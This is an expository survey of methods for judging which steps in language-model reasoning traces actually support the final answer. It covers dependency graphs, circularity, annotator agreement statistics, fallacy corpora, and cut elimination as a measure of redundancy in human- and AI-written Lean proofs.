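A definition of premises as "enough to verify" a step needs a limit on how much the verifier can do. Someone able to solve the whole pen problem at a glance could confirm 42 from the question alone, so no step would count as a premise. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) requires a step to be "locally derivable" from the question and the step's premises. The word "locally" has to limit the verifier's reasoning here, as a fixed depth of reasoning does for D'Agostino and Floridi.

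### Tracing back from the answer

Once the links are in place, scoring is mechanical. The scorer marks the final answer and every step it depends on, then traces back from each marked step in the same way until no new steps turn up. Any unmarked steps are unused. Liu, Zhang and Lei call the marked steps "answer-reaching" and the rest "off-path".

In the pen trace, step 8 depends on step 5, step 5 depends on step 2 and the question, and step 2 depends on the question. That marks three of the eight steps. The restatements, the remark about divisibility, the check and the circular step remain unmarked.

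Grouping the check with the others seems harsh, and Berdoz and colleagues collect a separate "verification" part of the graph. It contains the claims derived from the solution and anything else those claims rest on. The check belongs there because it uses the 42, but a remark after step 5 that 42 is divisible by 7 would belong there too. The boundary therefore separates what leads up to the solution from what follows it, which only roughly matches the division between solving and checking. In their puzzle traces, longer outputs tended to have more verification claims for each claim that supports the solution (a correlation of 0.53). Traces in which a larger share of the claims supported the solution also tended to have more accurate claims (0.58).

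### How a circle disappears

The score of three out of eight depends on which links the labeler chose. Suppose another labeler uses step 7, which already gives 42 as the number left, as the premise for step 8. Step 7 then rests on step 5, step 5 on step 4 (sixty pens), step 4 on step 2, and step 2 on step 1. Given the question, each premise is enough to verify the step that rests on it, and none is superfluous, so the labeler has followed PARC's definition. Yet six of the eight steps count as contributing, including both restatements and the circular step. The rule about originals would remove steps 1 and 4, but it would remove step 7 only if the labeler recognized it as a repetition despite its "so".

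The graph cannot reveal circular reasoning as a cycle, because its links run only from earlier to later steps. Liu and colleagues assume that there are no cycles, since a cycle would make some step depend on a step the model had not yet written. This is true of sentences, but a claim can recur. The claim "42 are left" appears in step 5, twice in step 7 and again in step 8, and a graph with a separate point for each sentence shows the circular argument as a line. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for process reward models (models trained to score the individual steps of a solution), defines circular logic as a chain that starts at a step and loops back to it. Taken literally, this never happens in a trace, because a model that returns to an earlier claim writes a new step with the old content.

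Pirozelli and colleagues exclude cycles because a premise that rests on its own conclusion lacks independent justification. Their program works back from the conclusion and accepts as premises only units it has not yet visited. If some units remain unattached and support each other, it merges them into one. The resulting diagram never contains a cycle, so the program cannot report a circular argument when the text contains one.

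Merging steps with the same content can reintroduce cycles. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* describes a program that first draws links only from earlier steps to later ones, then merges steps that repeat each other. About 10.8% of the steps belonged to a group of repeated steps. A merged step keeps the links of all its members, so a path of links can lead back to where it started. For the pen trace, an analyst would first split step 7 into its three statements and then list each distinct statement once.

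| Statement | Where it occurs | What the trace offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| There are 5 boxes of 12 pens | question, step 1 | given |
| Ana has 60 pens | steps 2, 4 | the 5 boxes of 12 |
| 60 is divisible by 4 | step 3 | the 60 |
| 42 are left | steps 5, 7 (twice), 8 | the 60 and the 18 given away; in step 7, "she gave away 18 of 60" |
| 42 + 18 = 60 | step 6 | addition |
| She gave away 18 of 60 | step 7 | "42 are left" |

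The fourth and last rows now support each other, which shows that the reasoning there is circular. The answer still has support from outside the loop, because "42 are left" also follows from the subtraction. Without step 5, the loop would be its only support. If only the first occurrence of each statement gets credit, steps 2 and 5 get credit and steps 1, 4 and 7 get none.

One risk of merging is merging too much. Pirozelli and colleagues merge units that paraphrase each other, but also units that form a coherent chain of reasoning, which could combine the multiplication with the subtraction and hide the inference between them. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a model either insert each new step into the graph or merge it with an existing one, and forbids separate points for mere calculations, even though the solution in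 the pen trace consists of calculations. *CoTJudger* (2026) gives more cautious instructions, under which a step that produces a new intermediate result is probably not redundant, and a redundant step repeats only one particular earlier step.

A loop can also be harmless. A labeler might draw an arrow from step 5 to the check, because the check uses the 42 from that step, and another arrow back, because a successful check supports the 42. The two arrows form a loop, even though the addition is true whatever anyone believes about Ana. Only the second arrow represents support, since the first shows where a number came from. The program that merges repeated steps is built on the opposite assumption, that the repetition it removes is exploration or verification. Under that assumption, even step 4, which checks nothing, would count as useful.

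The loop in step 7 appears in the graph only if the links record the reasons the model gives. Under PARC's definition, "she gave away 18 of 60" depends on the question and step 2, so the graph shows only the sound argument inside step 7. An analyst looking for circular wording has to follow the "since" and "so" of the text, but PARC's more charitable links are better for checking whether the answer has adequate support.

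### Errors that lead nowhere

Lee and colleagues used language models to label 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 steps. Five models had produced the traces while working on competition math, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. For math and science, a language model also judged which reasoning steps were wrong, though a hand check showed that about a fifth of the steps it flagged were not errors. The researchers could then follow each error forward to see whether any answer depended on it.

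In the three models trained for long reasoning, 79.6% of the errors had no link to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% were used in reaching a correct one. For example, a model can describe a molecule wrongly and still pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. These percentages come from 684 of the traces and appear to give equal weight to each combination of model and test. If each of the 8,134 errors counts equally, 82.8% had no link to the final answer.

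The share of errors left unused on math ranges from 63.9% for GPT-oss to 89.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Of the two models without such training, Qwen2.5-32B left only 33.7% of its math errors unused, while DeepSeek-V3 left 90.0% unused in math but only 28.9% in science. When a different model relabeled DeepSeek-R1's math traces, the unused share barely changed, to 89.7%, but the share of errors behind correct answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2% and the share behind wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore more reliable than the split between the other two groups.

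These figures cover only errors. They don't show how many correct steps are unused, so they don't measure padding. The researchers also examined 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had abandoned the approach, in 10 it had corrected itself soon afterwards, and in 3 it had rejected the assumption behind the step. Another 3 were linked to the answer, but the link was missing from the labels. Only 2 were irrelevant facts, such as the divisibility of 60.

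Corrections of this kind are common. On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks made along the way and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the new versions were right, compared with 64% of the old ones. The new versions led to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the old ones.

Whether an abandoned attempt counts as a contribution depends on which links one follows back from the answer. Following only *infer* links excludes the attempt, because none of the answer's premises come from it. If one also follows *proceed* and *execute* links, a failed calculation that prompted a new plan is connected to the answer through the steps that carried out the plan. Using only *infer* links is right for judging the finished argument but too narrow for judging the search, since the model may have needed the failure to find the method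 that worked.

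## How far do annotators agree on what supports what?

By one labeler's links, three of the pen trace's eight steps contribute; by another's, six do. Both sets of links fit the same definition of a premise. If people often differed this much, a trace's score would depend mostly on who labeled it. A program that draws the links would also be hard to test, because there would be no settled answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore have several annotators label the same text separately and measure how often they agree.

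### Why 94% agreement can be mediocre

In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German*, Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues (2020) had three native speakers annotate 50 reviews that students wrote of each other's business models. A link could run between a premise and a claim or between two premises, which gave 4,792 possible pairs. The annotators agreed 94.13% of the time on whether a pair was linked by support. But they marked only 7.41% of the pairs as support, so an annotator who marked none would have agreed with a typical colleague about 93% of the time.

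Chance-corrected agreement takes away this advantage. It compares the observed agreement with what annotators would reach if they labeled at random but used each label as often as they really did:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. The common versions are Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement and how many annotators they can handle. For the German reviews, alpha was 0.4903. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives (0.9413 − 0.4903) / (1 − 0.4903), or about 0.885, so guessing would have produced about 88.5% agreement. The annotators' 94.13% agreement is a little under halfway between that and 100%.

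The published figures are not exactly consistent. Two people who each linked a random 7.41% of the pairs would agree on 0.0741² + 0.9259² = 86.3% of them by chance, which would make alpha 0.57. Agreement is moderate by either this alpha or the published one.

An alpha of 0.49 here means that a second annotator confirms about 52% of the links that the first has drawn. Chance agreement of 88.5% implies that each annotator links about 6.1% of the pairs. Any two annotators disagree on 5.9% of the pairs, and in half of these cases (2.9% of all pairs) only the first has drawn the link. The second annotator therefore misses 2.9 of every 6.1 links that the first draws. The same calculation gives a confirmation rate of about 75% for the persuasive essays that Stab and Gurevych annotated.

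Both papers report lower figures, 35% and 60.5%, which seem to come from counting each agreement half as much as each disagreement. Of 100 links in the German reviews, a second annotator confirms 52 and misses 48. If the 52 count as 26, the share confirmed becomes 26 out of 74, or 35%. The same adjustment turns 75% into 60.5%.

Researchers often judge such results by the standard of Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha. He regards values above 0.8 as reliable and values from about 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. The agreement that Wambsganss and colleagues report falls short of his standard for reliability, even though their annotators had 15 pages of guidelines, several training sessions and three workshops. They call the agreement moderate but still conclude that people can annotate these links reliably.

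### Easier texts and harder questions

Agreement varies widely between corpora, partly because the texts differ and partly because annotators answer different questions. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) labeled Chinese school essays with fourteen types of relation. *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (Reisert, Inoue and colleagues, 2017) gave annotators existing links and asked why each one held. *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (Cabrio and Villata, 2014) asked whether statements that support each other in online debates also entail each other.

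| Source | Text | Annotators | Judgement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stab and Gurevych | 80 English student essays | 3 | is there a support link? (4,922 pairs) | 0.708 |
| Stab and Gurevych | the same essays | 3 | is there an attack link? | 0.737 |
| Wambsganss and colleagues | 50 German peer reviews | 3 | is there a support link? (4,792 pairs) | 0.49 |
| Ren and colleagues | 226 Chinese school essays | 2 per essay | where does a unit begin and end? | 0.95 |
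| Ren and colleagues | the same essays | 2 per essay | which relations hold? | 0.68 |
| Reisert and colleagues | 69 short texts, 270 links | 2 | why does the link hold? | 0.45 |
| Cabrio and Villata | 100 pairs from online debates | 2 | is the support also entailment? | 0.74 |
| Lee and colleagues | 31 reasoning traces | 2 per trace | what type of step is it? | 0.885 |
| Lee and colleagues | the same traces | 2 per trace | is there a link, and of what type? | 0.919 |

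The figure for the English essays depends on which pairs the researchers counted. In an earlier study of 90 essays, Stab and Gurevych had reached an agreement of 0.8. They attributed the later drop of about 0.1 to leaving out the links between claims and the major claim, which are easy to annotate because the type of each unit already determines them. Agreement on what a premise supports was lower in paragraphs with several claims or with a chain of premises, and traces consist largely of chains.

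The German reviews show how a chain of support can make claims hard to tell from premises. One reviewer objects that customers would wait twice as long for a parcel because the company orders each product from the cheapest supplier and packs it itself. The reviewer supports this reason with a passage from the company's business plan. The statement about ordering and packing is a premise for the objection, but without the objection it would be a claim, with the business plan as its premise. Annotators confused claims with premises more often than they confused either with text that had no role in the argument.

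Agreement also depends on the kind of text. Stab and Gurevych list a kappa of 0.83 for 112 very short German texts and 0.43 for sections of 24 German scientific articles. People wrote the short texts to fixed instructions, and each text contains a single argument of at most five units. A trace that solves a school problem is probably more like the short texts, while a trace about a research question is probably more like the articles.

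The 0.95 for boundaries in the Chinese essays comes from two experts deciding which neighboring sentences belonged together. Every sentence already had a label, so the figure doesn't measure whether people cut raw text into the same units. Of the 4,837 relations the annotators marked, 203 were restatements. But the 0.68 covers all fourteen relation types together, so it doesn't measure how well people recognize a restatement.

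### Agreeing on a link without agreeing on the reason

Agreement on the links in the short German texts had been high, with a kappa of 0.83, but agreement on how to explain them was much lower. Reisert and colleagues had two annotators explain 270 links, working from an English translation. For each link, the annotators each chose a pattern from a list and filled its slots with phrases from the text. In a typical pattern for support, the first statement calls something good and the second names a good consequence of it. The annotators agreed on both pattern and phrases for 125 links, or 46.3%. For the choice of pattern alone, kappa was 0.45.

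Many of the disagreements were between readings that both annotators found acceptable. One text was an argument that every country should abandon the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people. One annotator wrote that the death penalty harms innocent people, who are good, and the other wrote that it promotes the conviction of innocent people, which is bad. When the researchers showed each annotator the other's version, the two accepted each other's reading in 78 of the 145 disputed cases, which raised agreement to 75.2%. Discussing the rest raised it to 85.9%. One annotator rejected the other's reading more often than accepting it, so the two weren't simply being polite.

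In some of the remaining disputes, one annotator chose a pattern because it matched common knowledge, whether or not it was the writer's own reasoning. Readers of a trace can make the same mistake with step 7. Two annotators could agree that "she gave away 18 of 60" has support and still disagree about whether the reasoning is circular.

Mim, Inoue and colleagues (2022) also report moderate agreement on how arguments are attacked. In *LPAttack*, they had two annotators record how a counterargument attacks an argument, for instance by denying its premise or by granting the premise and giving something else more weight.

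Another difficulty is that one statement can support another without entailing it. In the debates that Cabrio and Villata studied, 69 of the 180 pairs in which one statement supported another (38%) were not entailments, so a reader could accept the first statement and still doubt the second. For example, one user argues that coca has very mild effects when chewed and is distinct from cocaine, which is a processed and concentrated drug. This supports another user's statement that the coca leaf in its natural state is not a narcotic, but doesn't entail it.

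The researchers also used a generous notion of entailment. They accepted that "coca can be classified as a narcotic" follows from an argument that rests largely on an expert committee's conclusion, although the committee could be wrong. A stricter notion would raise the 38%. A measure that credits a step only if it helps prove a later one would therefore ignore more than a third of the support these debaters offered. The pen trace does not have this problem because its useful links are calculations, but traces about debate topics do.

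### Relevance, sufficiency and circular argument

Some fallacies are failures of relevance or sufficiency, so corpora of fallacies come closer to the judgements needed for finding padding. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a corpus of 1,440 Italian social media posts in which two experts marked fallacies of twenty types. The work took about 380 hours. After each of five rounds, the experts discussed their differences, corrected slips, and kept the disagreements they considered genuine. Their agreement was 0.62 for finding the passages and 0.54 for naming the fallacy as well, measured with gamma, a chance-corrected statistic that gives partial credit when two marked passages overlap.

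The experts' agreement was 0.44 on red herrings, which divert attention to irrelevant issues, and 0.50 on hasty generalizations, which draw a conclusion from too small or unsuitable a sample. Agreement was lowest, at 0.34, on cherry picking, where a writer mentions only the favorable evidence. To apply that label, annotators have to know what the writer left out. Agreement was highest, at 0.71, on slogans, which are easy to spot from the wording, and on attempts to cast doubt on someone.

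Circular reasoning is the rarest type of fallacy in FAINA, with 20 of the 11,064 marked passages, or about ten per annotator. Agreement on it was 0.54, the same as for the whole corpus, but with so few cases, one or two different decisions could change that figure substantially. Ten circular posts are also too few to test a detector.

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) shows how unclear the category of circular reasoning can be. The paper combines several English fallacy corpora, relabels 200 of the texts, and merges begging the question with circular reasoning because their definitions were so similar. Its example is "We know God exists because he made everything." But it defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, and by this definition circular arguments are not fallacies. The premise that God made everything entails that God exists, just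 as "42 are left" entails "42 are left". An annotator who applied the general definition first would never use the circularity label.

Helwe and colleagues discussed every fallacious passage together and, where they could defend more than one label, accepted any of them. Roughly three in ten passages had more than one accepted label. They then asked four other people to annotate 20 of the texts and scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a person's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the person found (1 is perfect). The average was 0.75 for deciding whether there was a fallacy, 0.35 for its broad category and 0.19 for its exact type. When the researchers instead treated one of the four as the standard, the other three scored lower on the exact type, with averages from 0.09 to 0.14.

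Annotators agree more when the question is narrower. According to Helwe and colleagues, annotators of an earlier corpus who looked only for personal attacks reached a kappa of 0.79. Agreement also rises after discussion. For propaganda techniques in news articles, it rose from 0.26 to 0.60 once the annotators had reconciled their labels. But agreement after discussion partly measures whether people can accept each other's readings, so it is not evidence that another pair of annotators, working from scratch, would arrive at the same labels.

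Scores for the strength of an argument can also change when the argument is paraphrased. Lee and colleagues used a collection of 30,000 arguments that many people had rated from 0 to 1. One argument was that capital punishment is against God's will, and another was that only God decides who lives and dies, so capital punishment should not exist. The two are nearly equivalent, but the first scored 0.42 and the second 1.0. If someone used these raw scores to measure what a step adds, a paraphrase could appear to add more than twice as much as the original. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores of equivalent arguments.

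### Labeled reasoning traces

Agreement on reasoning traces looks excellent. Lee and colleagues report an alpha of 0.885 for step types and 0.919 for links in ReasoningFlow, the scheme with eight types of step and fourteen types of link. Both are well above 0.8 and much higher than anyone achieved for links in the essays or the peer reviews.

The conditions favored agreement. The annotators were four of the researchers who built the scheme, with two working on each trace. One of them had cut the traces into steps beforehand, so disagreement about where a step ends could not lower the figures. All 31 traces came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and dealt with problems in math, physics and chemistry, where it is usually clear which numbers a calculation uses. The two annotators on each trace did work separately and discussed their differences only afterwards. But the study doesn't show how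 well annotators would do with only the written guidelines, which is all that two of the three essay annotators had.

The annotations cover 122,630 pairs of steps, nearly all of them unlinked. In the larger set of model-labeled traces, each step has between 1.3 and 2 incoming links on average. If the same holds for the 1,657 steps here, the annotators linked about 2% of the pairs. Their raw agreement must then have been about 99.7%, with about 400 disagreements.

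Alpha corrects for the rarity of links, so this imbalance alone can't explain the 0.919. But it corrects only for blind guessing, in which a link from step 1 to step 50 is as likely as one from step 49 to step 50. According to the guidelines, some types of link mostly connect steps no more than two apart. Two careless annotators who both linked each step to its neighbor would easily beat chance. Agreement on links between distant steps would be more informative, since those links show whether an early result was ever used.

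The most common disagreement about step types was whether a step is reasoning or something else. For example, the model wrote that it could find the coordinates of X with the midpoint formula because Z is the midpoint. One annotator called this reasoning, and the other called it planning. It is a bit of both, because it states what to do next and why that will work. Someone who counts only reasoning as a contribution would have to decide how to classify such steps.

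None of the eight types means "adds nothing", but reflection, a comment on earlier steps, comes closest. The guidelines tell annotators to make sure that the trace would still be logically complete without such a step. The type includes filler such as "I got this problem here", but also remarks such as "I'm clearly making a mistake here", which often carry information. In the three models trained for long reasoning, 78.1% of the math and science steps that drew a positive remark were correct, compared with 45.6% of those that drew a negative one. So a step may add information even if annotators agree perfectly that the argument doesn't need it.

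The restatement label is stricter. It applies only to steps that contain nothing new, and even a trivial derivation counts as reasoning. Annotators can probably apply this rule consistently, but the label covers only repetition, not idle remarks such as the one about divisibility.

### How well do models reproduce the labels?

Human annotation is too slow for long traces, so most studies use language models to label them. Lee and colleagues tested several models on the 31 traces, giving each the human division into steps. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 for step types, 0.865, and its alpha against the human labels was 0.820, not far below the 0.885 between humans. The gap was much wider for links. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.646 and an alpha of 0.677, compared with an alpha of 0.919 between humans. GPT-5.1 reached an alpha of 0.604. These models are from an earlier generation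 than the current ones.

The researchers also report higher figures, 0.909 for types and 0.869 for links, from 30 other traces where a person corrected the model's labels instead of annotating from scratch. People tend to leave plausible labels alone, and the researchers expect that annotating from scratch would give lower scores. For links, 0.869 measures how much of the model's work a reader finds acceptable, while 0.646 measures how much of it a reader would have produced independently.

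Dividing the text into steps adds some disagreement, though less than one might expect. Where a model's steps differed from the human ones, one side had almost always split a sentence that the other left whole, and the model split more finely in nearly two-thirds of these cases. In the examples the researchers examined, these differences left the shape of the graph much the same.

Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, do badly when traces differ from their training data. Lee and colleagues decided against using them to find errors because models such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had not been trained on long traces with planning and reflection. Between 24% and 51% of the errors these models flagged were in planning or reflection steps, which can't be wrong in the way a calculation can.

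Argument miners face a similar problem when they move between corpora, because corpora follow different conventions. Ren and colleagues asked models to find the units in the Chinese essays and name their types, with credit only for exact matches. GPT-4 reached an F1 of at most 0.33, even with three worked examples. ChatGLM, with only nine billion parameters, reached 0.59 after training on the corpus. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison suggests that much of the task is learning where these annotators draw boundaries and what they call each unit. That knowledge may be useless or harmful on other corpora. When Helwe and colleagues relabeled their 200 texts, only 71.5% received a label similar to the original. They attribute the mismatches mainly to differences between the lists of fallacies.

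In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to check both a label and the reasoning behind it. Fifteen models or model settings, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, named the fallacies in 107 statements about climate change and explained their choices. A program translated each explanation into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. More than 90% of most models' labels came with an explanation that passed the check, but only 18% to 24% of the labels matched the human ones.

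The match is low partly because of how the models answered. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels, but the annotators gave the statements at most 167, so at least 123 of GPT-5's labels would have gone unmatched even if it had found every human label. It found about 53 of them, roughly a third, which is still poor, though some of its unmatched labels may be defensible readings that the annotators did not record.

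The high pass rate shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions written into the Lean translations. In the researchers' example, a model calls a statement a faulty generalization because its evidence is vague, its claim is unspecific and its conclusion is broad. The translation assumes all three points, along with a rule that any statement with these features is a faulty generalization. Lean then confirms that the label follows, which is trivial given those assumptions. The proof doesn't check whether the evidence is actually vague, which is the question annotators disagree about.

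### How disagreement limits a test

Even a perfect measure of support would disagree with an annotator's labels wherever the annotator is wrong. If the annotators' errors are independent and they use each label about equally often, kappa is roughly the correlation between two annotators, and its square root is the correlation between one annotator and the truth. The highest correlation to expect with one annotator's labels is therefore about √0.49 = 0.70 for the German reviews and √0.708 = 0.84 for support in the English essays. A measure with a correlation of 0.7 could be as good as the German labels can show, but clearly flawed by the standard of the essays. Combining several annotators' labels raises this limit, because independent errors partly cancel out.

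The limit is tighter when a score depends on a path of links instead of a single link. In the pen trace, step 2 counts as contributing only if the labeler links it to step 5 and links step 5 to step 8. If a labeler finds each link with a probability of 0.646, the F1 of the best model in ReasoningFlow, it finds both 42% of the time. A human who reproduces 92% of another annotator's links would find both 85% of the time, but would find every link in a ten-link path only 43% of the time. A missing link makes a useful step look unused, and a false link can do the reverse.

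This calculation is a worst case because it assumes that errors are independent, that only one path leads from the step to the answer, and that a link with the wrong type is as bad as no link. Many steps have more than one path. Still, errors accumulate with distance, so a score based on links is less trustworthy for the early steps of a long trace than for the late ones.

Annotators can also disagree without either being wrong. In Reisert and colleagues' study, annotators accepted each other's reading in more than half of their disputes about why a link holds. A test that counts only one of these readings as correct will penalize a measure for giving the other, which is why Helwe and colleagues accept every label they can defend. This makes the test more lenient, because a measure can pass an ambiguous case with either answer, even if it has no good basis for that answer.

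High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels capture what a step adds, because annotators can agree by following the same rule. Reisert and colleagues include restatement in their list of patterns that explain why one statement supports another. Annotators trained on that list could all agree that "her boxes hold sixty pens" supports "she has 60", while annotators trained on ReasoningFlow could all call it a restatement, from which no inference starts. A measure that gives credit to step 4 would match the first set of labels but not the second.

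## Which steps of a formal proof can be removed, and what does that show?

Ordinary language often leaves unclear which earlier claim a step relies on. This is one reason annotators draw different links between steps. In a formal proof, every step cites the results it relies on, and a computer rejects the proof if those results don't justify the step. We can therefore remove a step and see exactly how that affects the rest of the proof, without anyone having to judge which steps depend on it.

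### Doing without intermediate claims

A formal proof is a tree. The theorem is at the root, each node is one inference, and the branches leading to a node prove the premises of that inference. In a strict tree, a result needed in two places must be proved in both. Mathematicians avoid this repetition by proving the result once and citing it afterwards.

Logicians call the rule that allows this *cut*, and use the same word for the intermediate claim. If Γ and Δ are lists of assumptions and ⊢ means "proves", the rule is:

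from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C

If Γ proves A, and Δ together with A proves C, then Γ and Δ together prove C. The claim A connects the two proofs but doesn't appear in the result.

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed how to convert any proof in standard first-order logic into one without cuts. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a version of the argument, which replaces each cut with cuts on simpler claims. Suppose a proof establishes "B and D" and then uses it only to obtain B. To establish "B and D" it must have proved B, so we can use that proof directly and drop the conjunction. If the steps that build the claim and take it apart aren't adjacent, the procedure first moves the cut up the tree until they are. Each move shrinks either the claim or the proofs above the cut, so the process must end. The finished proof contains only parts of the theorem's formulas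 and instances of those parts. In principle, no theorem of pure logic needs a lemma that introduces an idea from outside the theorem.

Eliminating a cut can make a proof much longer, because we copy the proof of the cut claim to every place that cited it. If a proof uses 30 claims, each cited twice in the proof of the next, the cut-free version contains the proof of the first claim 2³⁰ times, which is more than a billion. Growth can be far worse if the claims themselves have the form "if A then B", because substituting one proof into another then creates new cuts. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found proofs that grow beyond any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) showed that the height of the tower can come within a constant of the depth of the most complex formula in the original proof.

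*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) gives a valid inference that takes a few pages to derive using a handful of lemmas. Any derivation without cuts would be far too long for anyone to write down. Gentzen's theorem therefore shows only that lemmas can be removed in principle. A step can be removable in this sense even if nobody could produce the resulting proof.

### When does a claim pay for itself?

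Most cuts are much less dramatic. Aryal illustrates them with a small theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. With the two assumptions labelled hab and hbc, the proof has two lines:

```
have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The first line proves the intermediate claim a ≤ c, because ≤ is transitive, and labels it hac. The second applies a library theorem that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. To eliminate the cut, we put the proof of hac where its label was:

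`Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)`

The label hac is gone, but the proof still uses transitivity. This cut is linear because the proof uses hac only once, so eliminating the cut just moves the proof of hac. If the second line had not used hac, the cut would have been dead, and we could have deleted the first line. If the proof had needed a ≤ c in two places, the cut would have been shared, and eliminating it would have meant writing the transitivity step twice.

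Only a shared cut can shorten a proof. Suppose a claim has a proof of p steps and the rest of the proof uses it u times. If we keep the claim, we write its proof once, cite it u times and spend one more step on the cut itself, for a total of p + u + 1. If we eliminate it, we write u copies of its proof, which takes u × p steps. The claim pays for itself when u × p is greater than p + u + 1, or equivalently when

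(u − 1) × p > u + 1

| Uses (u) | Steps with the claim, if p = 10 | Steps without it | Effect of keeping it | Smallest p that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 longer | none |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 longer | none |
| 2 | 13 | 20 | 7 shorter | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 30 | 16 shorter | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 25 shorter | 2 |
| 10 | 21 | 100 | 79 shorter | 2 |

A linear cut always adds two steps, however long its proof is. A claim with a one-step proof also lengthens the overall proof, because it saves only u − 1 steps and adds u + 1. A formal restatement is such a claim. Its whole proof is a citation of the earlier claim, so it adds length no matter how often later steps cite it.

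In the pen problem, the remark that 60 is divisible by 4 corresponds to a dead cut. Once we remove that remark, the check, and the circular step, only the subtraction uses 5 × 12 = 60. The multiplication is then a linear cut, and we could shorten the proof by writing (5 × 12) − 18 = 42. By this standard, the divisibility remark and the multiplication both lengthen the proof unnecessarily, although only the divisibility remark is idle.

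### Three measures in bits

Aryal turns the rule into measures of a whole proof by comparing the number of points in three trees: the proof as written, its cut-free form, and the optimal layout, which keeps only the original cuts that make the proof smaller.

- Cut compression, κ = log₂(cut-free size / written size), is how much the author's cuts shorten the proof.
- Compressibility, χ = log₂(cut-free size / optimal size), is how much they could shorten it if the author kept only the useful ones.
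- Layout redundancy, ρ = log₂(written size / optimal size), is how far the written proof is from that optimum.

Each bit is a factor of two in proof size, and κ = χ − ρ. Suppose a proof has two intermediate claims, each with a ten-step proof, and 20 other steps, and uses one claim three times and the other once. The table gives a written size of 20 + 14 + 12 = 46, a cut-free size of 20 + 30 + 10 = 60, and an optimal size of 20 + 14 + 10 = 44. So κ is log₂(60/46) = 0.383 bits, χ is 0.447 bits and ρ is 0.064 bits.

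Compression can also be negative. If we count each theorem, assumption and label in the small Lean proof as one step, the proof has six steps with its cut and four without it, so its κ is log₂(4/6), or about −0.58 bits.

A proof's cut-free form can be too large for a program to build. Some proofs in mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs, have hundreds of nested cuts, and their cut-free forms are 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large as the originals. Even 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Aryal's program finds the exact size without building the whole form. It stores each distinct piece once and calculates how many times it would appear.

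### Do AI-written proofs waste more?

Aryal mainly compares mathlib with a library of mathematics that OpenAI's models wrote. He compiled 96 of that library's 524 projects, drawn at random, and added smaller collections from other AI systems, including a proof about sphere packing by Math Inc's system Gauss and AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Since mathlib's reviewers shorten and polish proofs before accepting them, Aryal also included two human research projects that had not been through this process. The measurements cover proofs with at least ten steps.

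| | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 |
| Proofs with a cut | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Share of cuts that are dead | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Share of cuts that are linear | 74% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Share of cuts that are shared | 25% | 22% | 16% | 9% | 10% |
| Compressibility χ (mean bits) | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
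| Redundancy ρ (mean bits) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.174 |
| Proofs larger with their cuts | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Share of available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% | 30% |
| The same, where no automation is called | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% | not given |

Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Most of this gap arises because OpenAI's proofs contain such claims more often. Among proofs that contain any, about 85% of OpenAI's (40 out of 47) are larger because of them, compared with roughly 76% of mathlib's (13 out of 17). The intermediate claims that human authors state inside a proof therefore usually make it larger too.

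The excess is also small in absolute terms. A redundancy of 0.071 bits means that a typical OpenAI proof is about 5% longer than its optimal layout, compared with about 1% for mathlib and 14% for the sphere-packing proofs. But the excess is consistent, since a randomly chosen OpenAI project has higher redundancy than a randomly chosen mathlib project 95% of the time. It has higher redundancy than a human research project 85% of the time, so mathlib's polishing explains only part of the difference.

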